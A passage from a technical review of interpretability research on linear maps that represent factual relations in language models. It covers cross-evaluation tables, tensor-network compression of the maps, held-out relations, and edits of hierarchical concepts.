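With 47 relations, this produces a table of 47 × 47 = 2,209 scores. The 47 on the diagonal come from testing each map on its own relation. As before, Christ and colleagues compare the output with the true object, not with the model's answer.

Suppose three coordinates of a hidden state represent association with Japan, association with Italy, and being a food. Osaka is (1, 0, 0) and sushi is (0.8, 0.1, 1). An affine map from cities to countries scores Japan and Italy by multiplying each of the first two coordinates by 3 and adding 2. It ignores the third coordinate. Osaka gets 5 for Japan and 2 for Italy, and sushi gets 4.4 and 2.3, so Japan scores highest for both. If the model instead stored the origins of foods along other coordinates, sushi might be (0, 0, 1) in these three, and both countries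 would score 2. The map works for foods only if the model uses similar directions for the countries of cities and foods.

On the 2023 dataset, most maps scored highest on their own relation, and Christ and colleagues describe the table of scores as close to diagonal. But many scores off the diagonal were above zero, and several exceeded 0.7. They therefore built an extended dataset of 79 relations, including groups that they expected to share a property. The table shows the results for some of these groups in GPT-J.

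| Expected property | Example relations | Did the maps transfer within the group? |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Country of a landmark; country where people speak a language | Yes |
| Antonym | Opposite of an adjective; opposite of a noun | Yes |
| Identity | Maker of a computer chip; mathematician a theorem is named after | Yes |
| Gender | Gender associated with an occupation; gender of an athlete | Only within two separate subgroups |
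| Age | Young of an animal; age associated with an occupation | No |

The identity group contains relations where the map only has to return part of the subject, as when the name of a theorem includes the name of a mathematician. These relations cover topics as different as chips and theorems. Groups of relations with transferable maps also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B, so the pattern is not specific to GPT-J.

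The failure of the age group shows that relations can share a theme without having interchangeable maps. "Lamb" and "young" both relate to age, but "lamb" names an animal and "young" describes a person. Without an independent way to tell which relations share a property, the explanation risks being circular, since one could always name a property after finding that two maps are interchangeable.

### Compressing the matrices

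Christ and colleagues also asked how many numbers it takes to describe a collection of maps. For GPT-J, the full matrices for 47 relations have about 788 million entries in total. Stacking them gives a three-way array, with axes for the input coordinate, the output coordinate and the relation. A tensor network represents such an array as a product of smaller arrays.

Written with ordinary matrices, the simpler of their two networks is

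W_R = B (r₁T₁ + r₂T₂ + … + r_kT_k) A

Here A reduces the subject representation from 4,096 numbers to a much shorter list, and B expands the result back to 4,096. All relations share A, B and the small matrices T₁ to T_k, and only the weights r₁ to r_k differ. The network computes these weights by multiplying a vector for the relation, taken from the language model, by another shared matrix, C.

With 50 numbers in the shortened list and k = 8, the network has the following parameters:

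| Part | Size | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 × 4,096 | 204,800 |
| B | 4,096 × 50 | 204,800 |
| C | 8 × 4,096 | 32,768 |
| T₁ to T₈ | 8 × 50 × 50 | 20,000 |
| Total | | 462,368 |

This is about 1,700 times fewer than 788 million. The constant terms add 50 more, because the researchers append a 1 to every subject vector and let the network learn an extra column of A.

Many maps can be mixtures of the same few matrices, as in Paccanaro and Hinton's circle of digits, where "+3" can be a rotation by 108 degrees. A rotation by any angle θ is cos θ times the identity matrix plus sin θ times the matrix for a quarter turn, so "+3" is −0.31 times the identity matrix plus 0.95 times the quarter-turn matrix. The other additions use the same two matrices with different weights.

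On the 2023 relations, tensor networks with fewer than a million parameters scored higher than the maps estimated from Jacobians, which averaged 0.41. Christ and colleagues kept the language model fixed and trained each network from scratch to predict the first token of the correct objects, rather than compressing the Jacobian maps by factoring them. The Jacobian maps used only eight examples per relation, so the networks' higher scores may come from more data and a different objective.

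The comparison with 788 million parameters also makes the reduction look larger than it is. The dataset has only 11,089 facts, so even a network with 462,368 parameters has about 42 per fact. Full matrices have far more entries than anyone needs to predict so few tokens.

A fairer baseline in the same study is a separate low-rank matrix for each relation, trained with the same objective. The tensor networks outperformed this baseline with fewer parameters, so sharing parts between relations helps. They also did better with the plain formula above than when a small non-linear network processed the relation vector first.

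The small tensor networks depend on structure in the language model's own representations, so memorisation cannot explain all of their success. When the researchers replaced the subject and object vectors with fixed random ones, the networks scored close to zero even on the facts used for training. With the original vectors, their accuracy on unseen subjects is modest. On the 2023 dataset, the trained network did at least as well as always giving the most common answer in 34 of 47 relations. On the extended dataset, its mean score was 0.42, compared with 0.30 for that baseline.

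Shared properties also don't fully explain the compression. Christ and colleagues obtained that result on the 2023 dataset, where few maps work for other relations, yet they present cross-evaluation as the explanation. Maps can share A, B and the small matrices without being interchangeable, just as "+3" and "+5" are different rotations built from the same two matrices. The researchers acknowledge that the networks use some structure beyond the overlap in meaning but don't identify it. One candidate is that all the maps read from the same layers and write to the same decoder head, so they may need only a few hundred of the 4,096 directions at each end.

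### Relations left out of training

Because the network computes the weights from a vector for the relation, it can produce a map for a relation that was not in its training data. To test this, Christ and colleagues trained a network on about three quarters of the extended dataset and evaluated it on the other 20 relations. This network was larger, with k = 10 and lists of 300 numbers, which gives about 3.4 million parameters.

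The new maps did better than always guessing the most common answer in 15 of the 20 relations, and in 12 they did better than a map estimated from the new relation's own Jacobians. But they worked only for relations so similar to one in the training set that the two relations' maps were already interchangeable. The network had learned to pick a suitable existing map, such as a country map for a new country relation, but not to construct a map for a new kind of relation.

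Arithmetic gave a very different result. The researchers made 50 relations such as "number plus 6" and "number minus 3", each with 101 to 201 examples, and again held out a quarter of the relations. Over three runs, the average score was 0.992 on the training relations and 0.96 on the held-out ones. When random vectors replaced the relation vectors, the network could still memorise its training examples but did much worse on held-out pairs, so with the original vectors it was using information about the numbers in the relations' names.

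These held-out relations are mostly easy to interpolate. The dataset includes every addition from 0 to 19 and every subtraction from 1 to 20, so a network tested on "plus 6" has usually been trained on "plus 5" or "plus 7". A harder test would hold out a whole range, such as "plus 10" to "plus 19". Factual relations may have no comparable order, since no relation is halfway between "capital of" and "currency of".

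### Shared properties or shared answers

A simpler explanation for much of the overlap in cross-evaluation is that related relations share answers. Every map in the country group has a constant term that can favor country names, and a map that often outputs "France" will be right for some landmarks and foods without using any information about them.

Different relations can also share answers. In the 2023 dataset, the capital is also the largest city for up to 15 of the 24 countries, so a perfect map for capitals could score up to 0.63 on largest cities even if the model computed the two answers in completely different ways.

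The scores for gender are hard to interpret without a baseline. Maps for the genders associated with occupations, university degrees and personal characteristics all score around 0.65 on one another's subjects, and the occupation map does better on characteristics than the map made for characteristics. But these relations have only two answers, "man" and "woman", so always giving the more common one would score at least 0.5. Each cell of the cross-evaluation table needs two controls, the score from always giving the most common answer for the relation being tested and the score from the map's constant term alone. A map that uses the property the relations share should beat both.

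It would also help to use separately estimated maps, because maps taken from one tensor network share most of their parameters and so inevitably overlap somewhat.

However, shared answers don't fully explain why maps transfer between relations. The gender relations split into one subgroup about roles, such as occupations and degrees, and another about named people, such as actors and athletes. Maps did not transfer between the subgroups, even though all the relations have the same two answers. The split is also evidence against the maps extracting a general gender property, because a map that did so would work for both nurses and named actors.

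Antonyms are better evidence of a shared map. The opposites of nouns are mostly different words from the opposites of adjectives, so a constant that favors particular answers would not help much, and the matrix must do something useful for both. However, "opposite of" is one relation that the dataset divides by part of speech, not a property stored with a word in the way that Japan might be stored with sushi.

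The most direct way to separate the two explanations is to compare relations that have the same subjects and kind of answer but different correct answers. Rohweder and colleagues provide such a case with 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. A single map for both relations would give one city per country, so it could be right at most 22 times out of 44. The two separate maps were right 12 times each, 24 in total, so they must give different answers for at least two countries. But this margin is narrow, and with randomly chosen reference subjects the averages were 10.7 and 11.3, which total 22. The totals alone therefore can't show that the two maps are much better than a single map for "important city". Counting how often the capital map gives the largest city instead, such as Sydney for Australia, would be more informative.

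Arithmetic is the clearest case where the maps must be distinct. The number 13 has to become 19 under "plus 6" and 10 under "minus 3", so no single property of 13 can supply both answers. The trained maps perform these operations almost perfectly. This result conflicts with the general conclusion in the abstract of Christ and colleagues that linear maps "do not encode distinct relations". The near-diagonal table for the 2023 dataset also conflicts with that conclusion, because it shows that most maps work best on their own relation.

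Hernandez and colleagues showed that one map can work for most subjects of a relation, which can be true even if some relations share a map. A single function can give the country for both cities and foods, because they are different inputs. Whether we call this one relation or two depends on how we divide the dataset. *Our work on how LLMs store relations selected as NeurIPS Spotlight paper*, a summary from the researchers' own Rényi Institute, makes the more defensible claim that many of the maps overlap and do not act like unique keys. Relations with the same subjects, such as a country's capital and its currency, still need different maps.

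### Maps that predict in a new domain but fail to edit

Cross-evaluation measures only predictions, and a map can predict an answer from directions that the model doesn't use. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) compared maps across domains using both predictions and edits. They studied hierarchies such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia, in which each item belongs to the next. The five domains were locations, people, organizations, organisms and research topics.

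They used eight examples to estimate a separate LRE for each domain and each level of the hierarchy, then inverted it to get a direction for each parent, as Chanin and colleagues did for linear relational concepts. To test whether the maps generalise, they trained on some branches of a hierarchy and tested on others. For locations, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa.

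The table shows the results within each domain for Llama 3.1 8B, beside those for a support vector machine. Accuracy is the share of items matched to the right parent. An edit succeeds if it makes the new parent more probable than the old one.

| Domain | LRE directions: accuracy | LRE directions: edits | Support vector machine: accuracy | Support vector machine: edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
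| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| People | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Organizations | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.28 |

The LRE directions did better in every domain, although the support vector machine had seen some of the test data. Sakata and colleagues then applied maps estimated in one domain to another, for example using a map estimated from organisms to place cities in countries. Accuracy stayed fairly high for many pairs of domains, but edits worked much less often, and almost never for some pairs.

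Shared answers cannot explain the cross-domain accuracy, because no animal belongs to Eastern Asia and no city is a mammal. But the accuracy may not require a shared hierarchical map either. To find a direction for "Japan", the method starts from the model's representation of the word "Japan" in a later layer. That representation may already resemble the representation of "Osaka" in an earlier layer, and a matrix from the wrong domain could preserve some of the resemblance. Replacing the matrix with the identity, or with a random matrix of the same rank, would show how much the transferred matrix contributes to the accuracy.

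The researchers also compared which input directions the maps use. If V_A and V_B contain the r most important input directions of two maps, the overlap is

(1/r) ‖V_AᵀV_B‖²

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if both maps use the same r-dimensional space and 0 if their spaces are at right angles. Two random 160-dimensional spaces would have an overlap of about 160/4,096, or 0.04, in Llama 3.1 8B. The measured overlap was consistently lower between domains than within them, which helps explain why the edits failed.

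Sakata and colleagues nevertheless argue that the domains arrange their hierarchies in a similar way. They compared the shapes of the domains' sets of parent directions by tracking how clusters and loops form as one connects points that are farther and farther apart. The average difference was 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and a set of nouns from ordinary text. The comparison is poorly matched because the parent directions are averages passed through an inverted map, while the nouns are unprocessed hidden states. Directions computed in the same way from non-hierarchical relations would be a better control.

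One could also test the property reading with edits, by using the inverse of the city map to change the origin of sushi from Japan to Italy. If this made the model answer "Italy" about as often as an edit with the food map does, cities and foods would share a mechanism as well as a set of answers.
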